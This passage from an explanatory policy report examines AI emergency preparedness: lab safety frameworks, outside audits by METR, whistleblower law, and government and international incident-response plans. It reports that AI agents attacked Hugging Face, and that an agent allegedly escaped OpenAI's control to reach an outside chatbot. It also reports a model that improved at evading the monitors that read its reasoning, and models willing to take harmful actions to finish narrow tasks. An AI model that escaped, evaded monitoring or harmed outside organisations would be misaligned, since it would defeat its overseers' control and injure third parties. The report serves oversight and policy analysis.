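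A real emergency may cross those boundaries. One of Mengesha's examples is a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory. The AI developer might treat it as a cyber incident while the laboratory worried about a pathogen, without either knowing the other's plans. Another example is a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Mengesha found no explicit triggers or response procedures for such cases in the frameworks.

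The paper's explanation is mainly economic. A lab that keeps an emergency team ready, or slows a product to prepare for failure, bears the cost itself, but most of the benefits go to other people. A precise plan also limits what managers can do later, so they may prefer to stay vague, especially when they are negotiating with regulators or competing with other labs.

Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough money to avert a climate disaster. When the players don't know how much is enough, cooperation tends to collapse, even among those who want it to succeed. Labs are in a similar position if they disagree about how much risk is too much and don't know how the others would react to a warning. The comparison is only suggestive, since a few companies that can talk to each other have options that players in an experiment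 may not.

#### Can a plan be useful and secret?

Labs have a security reason for keeping detailed procedures private. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarize what it publishes about test results and safeguards "to protect intellectual property or safety". The same reasoning applies to an emergency plan. An attacker who knew which behavior set off an alert could stop just short of it, and a model that had read the plan might do the same. An intruder with a list of backup communication channels would know what to disable first.

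But a lab could publish much of its plan without that risk. It could say which office can order a shutdown, how long that office has to decide, which authorities the lab will call and when the lab last held a drill, while keeping phone numbers and technical details private. OpenAI has already published its 30-minute limit. Similarly, people living near US nuclear plants receive basic emergency instructions every year without learning everything about the plants' security.

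Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" that would let organizations share more than they could safely publish. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel would choose the scenarios. Labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. For a scenario in which a model's weights are stolen, a lab might promise to tell cloud companies within an hour what the model can do, and a cloud company might explain how it would search for unauthorized copies. The authority would then look for gaps, such as two organizations each expecting the other to warn hospitals.

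The list of scenarios could be public, while only the authority and the organizations that needed the plans could see them. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or public computing resources. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond would give companies a financial reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to file triggers they never expected to meet, so the authority would need the expertise and power to reject weak plans.

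## Is there evidence that labs follow their frameworks and can respond in time?

Labs carry out much of the routine work in their frameworks, but there is little evidence that they can stop a dangerous model quickly. In one example of the routine work, OpenAI rated both of its latest models Critical for cybersecurity and applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet, as thezvi recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It also published unwelcome results, including that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor in some tests at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI uses these monitors to catch agents that misbehave.

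For eleven months, one of Anthropic's main safeguards did not cover the company's chats with contractors. The safeguard is a set of automated filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractor chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The added risk may have been modest, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. Anthropic publicly disclosed the gap about four months after it closed.

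### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic made the disclosure in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14. The 186-page report covers the dangers of misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February.

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's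 comments but kept its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic had the level of risk right. Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. It gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training.

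Jurkovic and colleagues called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that the company left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for a second review, published on November 5. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They interviewed staff and saw test scores for unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold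 for automated AI research.

A threshold is useful only if the company recognizes when a model has crossed it. Anthropic writes the threshold and is the first to judge whether a model has reached it. It had updated the threshold since its previous risk report. METR could publish its disagreement but could not overrule the company.

Other researchers can't fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence about how fast its research was accelerating. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made checking harder. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator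 that has to keep them confidential.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest recent comparison of labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

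| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, including how well a company monitors and controls its models during internal use. The grades for safety frameworks are based on indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' published risk management. SaferAI also supplied evidence, but the institute's panel assigned the grades.

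The index has no separate grade for emergency response. The closest indicators cover how a company handled past incidents, whether it reports serious ones to governments, and how it reduces risks. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, so a B- for a safety framework doesn't show whether the company could stop a runaway agent.

Some of the panel's criticisms are relevant to emergencies. It was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. xAI had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model. The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group and commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Z.ai, a Chinese lab with an overall grade of D- and no published safety framework, was the company that received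 credit for "meaningful incident-response infrastructure."

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor disclosure is hard to tell apart from poor practice. Its evidence stops on June 3, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack or the companies' responses to it. Companies could also object to two of the 37 indicators, which don't measure how safely a company tests its models. One is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and the other is whether it took part in the institute's own survey.

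The companies that replied to the previous edition, in December 2025, didn't address its method. Google DeepMind promised to keep innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). xAI sent what looked like an automated message reading "Legacy media lies." OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not immediately respond.

### Minutes to detect an escape, two hours to stop it

The most specific public evidence on response times comes from California's lawsuit, which alleges that an AI agent escaped on September 20, 2026. OpenAI detected the alleged escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that the agent was based on an unidentified internal research model and reached an outside chatbot, and that nothing stopped the run automatically before human reviewers intervened.

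If that is accurate, OpenAI had become much better at noticing an escape by September. In July, it did not detect suspicious activity until eight days after agents entered Hugging Face's systems, when the attack there was already over. The delay in September came after detection, when somebody had to decide what to do.

The episode also came after OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule in August. OpenAI's targets allow an hour for alerting staff and pausing the activity, and the run allegedly continued for about twice that long. That doesn't prove a breach, because the rule covers training only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the state hasn't identified the model. The reviewers may also have seen the alert early and judged the activity harmless.

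Two hours could matter a great deal in a larger attack. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents that attacked it between July 9 and 13. Spread evenly over those five days, the average is:

17,600 actions ÷ 120 hours × 2 hours ≈ 293 actions

Hundreds of agents took part in July, while the September allegation concerns one agent and includes no claim of damage. But if a company can't yet stop one agent promptly, it has reason to worry about whether it could stop several hundred.

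OpenAI's public reply doesn't explain the two hours. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes a November 16 statement in which the company's spokesperson said that OpenAI had notified the organizations affected since July, but did not mention September 20. No court has tested the state's account.

There is also evidence that OpenAI's staff knew about weaknesses before the July attack. The company admitted afterwards that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from a group of state attorneys general, cites reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. A better-written framework would not by itself ensure that the company uses safeguards it already has or knows it needs.

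### Delays that no law required

Labs have also taken precautions that hurt their competitive position without being legally ordered to. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, it offered them to selected partners for cyberdefense. In a reply reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

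The measures Amodei announced on November 30 went further. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, so it moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

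The pause on general releases, announced the same day, will last until Anthropic's misuse filters improve. Staff must wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones, which might give them time to find a dangerous flaw before the model influences its successors. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can confirm when the run begins. The company also decides which research counts as safety work, and a project to make a model follow instructions better could plausibly be classified either way. Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including two new models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading.

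According to the same article, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on October 26. This makes the November announcement less newsworthy but more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. For that reason, the article's writer, a critic of the company, accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something.

How much time the delay bought is a separate question. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated in December 2026 that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is roughly 5% to 7% of six weeks:

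2 ÷ 42 ≈ 5%; 3 ÷ 42 ≈ 7%

The effect could be so small partly because only one company postponed one large run, while its smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continued. The estimate also comes from a very uncertain model of how AI research will progress, and it leaves out part of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay may be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

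According to thezvi's summary, Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, objected that Anthropic's legal compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also criticized a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' attacks on outside organizations were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals.

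Anthropic later backed away from that letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) attributes incidents of this kind partly to poor operational security. It also names two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The difference affects what a lab should do next, because engineers can quickly correct a wrongly connected test environment, but a model's willingness to do harm may reappear in the next one.

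### Who would find out if a lab broke its promises?

Much of the evidence so far has come from the labs. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its weapons filters, but Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was the first to announce it. California subpoenaed OpenAI for information about other incidents at the company, but says OpenAI replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Auditors and employees could inform outsiders more regularly.

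#### Auditors with limited independence

Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Until then, outsiders' access depends mostly on what each company allows. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit "embedded evaluators," outsiders who work inside a company and examine its safety practices over time.

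An embedded evaluator, who can watch a training run and talk to the engineers, could learn much more than a test before release would reveal. They might notice, for instance, that nobody responds to alerts at weekends. But Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. The two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and lab, which might rule out such an arrangement for the audits its law requires.

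*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to act as a check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab employees. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access. METR's two critical reviews are good evidence that these ties haven't made it uncritical, but they can't show what it would do if a harsher finding put its access at risk.

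In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone can yet audit the risk of losing control of AI. She notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to decide whether a model is safe, but it matters less for one checking whether a lab ran its monitoring or paused within 30 minutes, because the auditor can check both in logs.

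#### Which employees the law protects

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the payments team who found evidence of a hidden escape would not qualify, nor would an outside contractor. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking,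 and a lab can do something dangerous without breaking a law.

SB 53 also limits its protection to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or independent evaluators such as METR.

A company's culture can discourage employees from raising concerns even where the law protects them. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said AI companies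 "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that rules would not be enough without a change of culture.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on October 9, 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

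The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

Both accounts could be partly true. A lab has to keep some information private, since a leaked description of its monitoring could help an attacker or a competitor. An employee can also break a reasonable rule while doing useful work. But it is hard for outsiders to judge which conversations should be forbidden, and OpenAI both sets the rules and decides who has broken them.

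SB 53 might not have helped the three even if they had been reporting a catastrophic danger. It may well have covered them as safety researchers, but it doesn't list METR as a recipient. An OpenAI employee who wants to tell an outside evaluator about a missed alert now has to consider whether the way they do it could get them fired.

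## Do governments have emergency plans for a catastrophic AI failure?

The US government has published advice for labs whose agents act without permission, but no plan for its own response to a catastrophic AI failure. China's national emergency plan lists AI security as a danger to monitor. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian disaster-risk charity Good Ancestors therefore call China the only country with a national-level plan for an AI crisis.

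Governments have general emergency plans that would help in an AI disaster. Hospitals would treat the victims of a pathogen in much the same way whether or not an AI model had helped to make it, and a town would need generators whatever caused a blackout. But a general plan is unlikely to settle who would search data centers for copies of a runaway model, or who could order a cloud company to switch them off.

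### The United States

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended adding AI to the government's existing incident response procedures. It gave the main task to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. That task, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), includes work on standards and on "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that response teams take to an incident. The plan also encouraged the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to update its response playbooks for AI, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

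Ten months later, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants. Raunak and Cihon of NIST proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. Participants found problems that ordinary cybersecurity plans don't solve. For example, disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use several online services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants also warned that agents may cause damage faster than people can react.

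NIST now plans to revise its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and a "possible" second part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part, which is less certain, would cover a model that helps to make a weapon.

#### The October practices

The most detailed federal document so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16, 2026. (Trump had told agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence".) The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST counts it as progress on the Action Plan.

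The document introduces the term "control incident" for a case in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so breaks the limits its operator set. Nobody needs to be hurt for an event to count. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify, although California officials found that it didn't meet the threshold for a report under SB 53. The term excludes actions that an attacker causes by feeding an agent malicious instructions, because somebody did instruct the agent. The document also defines a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

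The summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* shows that the practices touch on all five matters a contingency plan has to settle.

| | Advice to companies |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Set clear indicators and severity scores for incidents and near misses |
| Decision-maker | Start or resume a run only when the company's leadership is satisfied with the risk |
| Action | Automatically shut down the activity, pause similar agents and cancel any credentials the agents obtained |
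| Notification | Tell the organizations affected, make any report the law requires, then voluntarily inform NIST and the NSA |
| Rehearsal | Run drills and simulations |

This is good advice, especially on automatic shutdown, which did not happen in OpenAI's alleged September escape. But each company still chooses its own trigger and severity scores, so two companies could rate the same event differently.

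A company can also ignore the practices without penalty. But according to National Law Review, they will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. If they do, a victim suing a lab for negligence could point to a precaution that three federal agencies recommended and the lab skipped.

Under the practices, a lab should inform NIST and the NSA, but the document doesn't cover what those agencies should do next. If a lab reported that a model had copied itself to servers abroad, officials would need a different plan.

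#### The cyber plan and CISA's exercises

The United States has had such a plan for major cyberattacks since 2016. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan put the FBI in charge of pursuing the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims, and the director of national intelligence's office in charge of intelligence support. A group drawn from these agencies coordinates the response to the most serious attacks.

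Officials could start from this arrangement if an agent attacked a chain of hospitals. But the plan was designed for human attackers, whom investigators can identify, arrest or deter. If the attacker is a runaway agent, the people best able to stop it may be engineers at the lab that trained it, and a plan from 2016 could hardly have given them a role.

In January 2025, CISA, the part of Homeland Security that deals with cyberattacks, published a separate playbook on how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related cybersecurity incidents and what the agency does with it (CISA, 2025). Its working definition of an incident, which Raunak and Cihon quote, covers events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of information stored on it. That clearly includes the theft of a model's weights, but not a model teaching a customer to make a pathogen,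 because nobody has broken into anything and the model is working as usual.

ExecutiveGov reports that two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency, helped shape the playbook. The first, in June 2024, brought more than 50 specialists from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia to discuss a cyberattack involving an AI system. The exercises' aims included examining how companies would respond to a multi-stage incident and finding weaknesses in industry and government response plans, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*.

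Exercises like these can reveal confusion about who does what, but they can't show whether engineers can shut a model down in time. They were also about cyberattacks and took place about two years before the attack on Hugging Face, so they are weak evidence that officials could handle a loss of control.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious groups, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

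The group must identify ways to improve how government and industry prepare for and respond to threats, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report based on POLITICO's account of the group's charter. It will look at energy, finance, transport, agriculture and emergency services, and the charter lists biosecurity and the water supply as particular concerns.

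The task force will also examine how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better with its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that one question is whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards.

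So far, the government has asked for recommendations on preparedness. The group has 120 days to report, which gives it until February 1, 2027, if the period began with the announcement. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, can extend its work or move its functions to another agency.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress. That is a serious weakness for emergency planning. A temporary group could write a good plan, but a permanent office would have to keep it up to date as phone numbers change, models with new abilities come out, and staff who took part in drills leave.

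The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which is its point of contact with Clayton's group. The six tasks listed in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* mostly concern investigations, prosecutions and policy advice. Prosecutors might help catch someone who stole a model, but containing the model isn't one of the listed tasks.

#### Is there a federal plan for a dangerous model?

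The Future Society, a nonprofit that helps officials prepare for AI emergencies, says that "no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold". The October practices came out later but don't contradict this, because they deal with agents that break their operator's limits, and a model can become able to design a pathogen without breaking any of those limits.

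The voluntary testing that Trump ordered in June is a partial exception, because it gives the NSA's director a decision to make at one kind of threshold. But that threshold covers only cyber abilities, and crossing it gives the government early access at most.

OpenAI released its Astra model two days after confirming that it had reached the company's Critical threshold. No published plan set out what federal officials should do in those two days.

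The Future Society's statement is therefore true of published plans, apart from the testing arrangement. But the June testing framework is classified, and intelligence and military agencies routinely keep their plans private, so an agency may have a secret procedure for a stolen or runaway model. There is firmer evidence that the unclassified work is unfinished, because NIST hasn't yet revised its main guide and the task force hasn't yet reported.

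A secret plan would also have to reach people outside the government. Officials could brief a few labs and cloud companies in confidence, but hospitals and county emergency offices could not rehearse their parts if they first learned of them during the attack.

Outside researchers have been asking for more preparation for at least two years. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the federal government's National Preparedness Report didn't mention AI risks. They imagined three emergencies: a model escapes human control, a foreign actor steals model weights, and users get past a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, employees at the lab are worried but don't know whom in the government to contact.

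The October practices partly solve that problem by naming offices at NIST and the NSA where companies can voluntarily report, but they don't cover an employee whose managers want to stay silent. Wasil and colleagues also recommended an emergency unit, a hotline whose staff know about AI, formal plans for particular scenarios and regular drills. CNAS, a Washington think tank, likewise made incident response one of three capacities in its 2025 report on preparing for AI.

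### California

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) can pass incident reports it receives under SB 53 to other officials, but it can't order a lab to stop using a model.

The office's ordinary disaster work could still be valuable. If a lab reported that an agent was about to attack hospitals, the office could warn local authorities and call on the state's cybersecurity specialists. But SB 53's deadlines don't ensure that the office would hear in time to do this.

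The governor has much stronger powers. The California Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency when people and property are in extreme danger, and it lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause. The governor can then issue orders with the force of law and take over private property. A governor might use these powers to make a data center in California disconnect a model, although the lab could challenge the order in court and copies in other states would keep running. SB 53 doesn't connect its reports to these powers, so officials would have to decide during the emergency whether a report was serious enough to justify using them.

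### China

China's leaders have officially recognized AI as a possible cause of national disaster. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

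Being on the list doesn't give AI a plan of its own, but it does bring AI into a system that already has officials, resources and procedures. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

- prevention and preparedness, when authorities try to reduce the danger and decide how they would respond;
- monitoring and early warning, when they look for signs of an emergency;
- response and rescue, when they contain it and limit the harm;
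- recovery and reconstruction, when they repair the damage and learn from it.

In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply these phases to companies offering generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. They also recommend automatic monitoring of what users ask and what the model answers.

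The common severity scale is an advantage over the US practices, which leave each company to set its own. If a lab and a ministry use the same levels, officials can decide in advance what to do at each level. But the guidelines are recommendations to companies, and a company that wrongly rated an incident at the lowest level might delay everyone else's response.

Zhang and colleagues find the largest gaps in the first two phases, because China's compulsory tests still mainly concern content and security. A draft standard from February 2024 did tell developers to pay attention to the dangers of models that copy themselves or help make weapons. The paper recommends that regulators require tests for such dangers and make developers adopt safety frameworks like those of Western labs.

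That would improve prevention more than emergency response. The paper compares its approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and acknowledges that safety frameworks mostly cover the first two phases. For the response, it suggests that companies cut off access to a dangerous model, that providers of computing power deny hardware to a model trying to spread, and that outside experts be ready to help. It also proposes regular tabletop exercises.

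China's response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, gives some evidence of how quickly the Chinese government can act. The agent spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Officials warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data, and regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies. An industry alliance told organizations to watch for abnormal behavior and shut down any risk they found.

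The episode shows that Beijing can restrict a risky product where it has authority over the users. It is much weaker evidence that officials could stop an agent that was copying itself without any users. Chinese ministries may have more detailed plans that they haven't published.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The British government publishes a National Risk Register, which describes possible serious emergencies and what responding to them would require. The 2023 edition treated AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning one that builds up over a long time, unlike a flood or a cyberattack. That fits some effects of AI, such as the spread of false information, but an escaped agent could become an emergency within hours. The register is the public version of a classified assessment, which may include scenarios that the register leaves out.

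The AI Security Institute has no power over labs, but it would be an obvious source of advice in an emergency because it may already know what a model can do and whom to call at the lab. Chatham House, a research institute in London, recommends giving such institutes a formal role in crises. It also notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already plays a central part in crisis response. The centre would probably be involved if an AI agent attacked computer networks.

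The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers broad powers of last resort. They can make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. They could try to use these powers to shut down a data center in Britain, but an American lab's main servers would be out of reach.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, considers governments underprepared for AI emergencies. In 2024 it warned that the UK's technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of incidents involving AI. Without one, officials might treat failures at a bank, a hospital and a port as separate problems and miss that all three used the same model.

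The European Commission could use its power to have a model recalled as an emergency action. The EU's code of practice has companies estimate when their models might pass the highest level of risk they have defined, and Zhang and colleagues point out that authorities could use these estimates to prepare.

Most of the people who would deal with the damage work for national governments. The EU has arrangements for coordinating its members in a crisis, including a 2025 blueprint for large cyberattacks. In an AI emergency, those arrangements would have to work with the Commission's AI Office.

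### Australia

Australia shows a problem with relying on existing plans. Its National AI Plan, released in December 2025, commits the country to handling AI incidents within its general crisis framework. The framework assigns each type of hazard to a minister and a department, but as Grundy and Sadler point out, AI doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

The closest match is a cyber incident, for which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. The definition, like the one in CISA's playbook, concerns the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, officials who treated it as a cyber incident might call in network specialists when they needed biologists and the lab that built the model.

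Grundy and Sadler want the framework to name AI incidents and a separate plan to set out who can authorize which actions. They also argue that AI companies and data center operators, most of which have never dealt with Australia's emergency system, should meet its officials before a crisis. Good Ancestors exists to campaign for changes like these, but readers can easily check its central point by looking at whether AI is among the hazards the framework lists.

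Their article also raises the problem of shutting down too much. If an essential service depends on a model, restricting the model could harm people who were in no danger from the original incident. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, says in its guide to incident response that an organization may suspend everything if it can't see what its AI system has done, because it may not know how far the damage extends. A plan that includes a shutdown therefore needs to cover how hospitals, banks and other users would manage without the model.

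### Arrangements between countries

A model can copy itself to a server abroad in minutes, so officials in one country may need help from another. Governments already have international rules for alerting one another to other dangers. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, they adopted a treaty under which they give one another and the International Atomic Energy Agency early notice of nuclear accidents. The International Health Regulations give a country 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization once it has assessed that an outbreak may be an international emergency.

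AI has almost none of this, according to the Future Society. Under the laws that require labs to report incidents, labs report to a state government or the European Commission. None of these laws requires a lab or an official to warn a foreign government whose hospitals might be affected next.

Some governments could use existing hotlines to report an AI emergency to each other. Washington and Moscow set one up after the Cuban missile crisis, and the American and Chinese militaries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. There may be private arrangements for using these lines in an AI emergency. But a call is useful only if the recipient understands and believes the warning. A Chinese official told that an American model was attacking Chinese networks by accident might well suspect a deliberate attack. In November 2024 presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over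 the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement didn't commit either country to report a runaway model.

Chatham House recommends setting up emergency back-channels and drafting agreements before a crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American negotiators had a draft ready years before enough governments were willing to accept it. A draft agreement on AI could likewise be kept ready until a disaster made governments more willing to sign, though it would not help contain that disaster.

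No international body has a clear responsibility for AI emergencies. Chatham House would prefer to give this role to the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members already test models together and have agreements with labs. It suggests that the network host rapid-response teams, starting with allied countries that share intelligence. Allies could probably agree on this sooner than the whole United Nations, but China was not a founding member of the network and is home to several leading labs. If a Chinese model escaped, or an American one reached servers in China, the teams would need the cooperation of the Chinese government, which had not helped plan the response.

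## What would a workable plan for loss of control contain?

A workable plan would limit in advance what a model can reach, define the signs that control is failing, name someone to take each step in response, and set a test for when it is safe to switch systems back on. Researchers have published four main designs since mid-2025, and each covers some of these parts much better than others. Anyone carrying one out today would also depend on cloud companies, victims and foreign governments that mostly have no duty to help.

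### RAND's three stages

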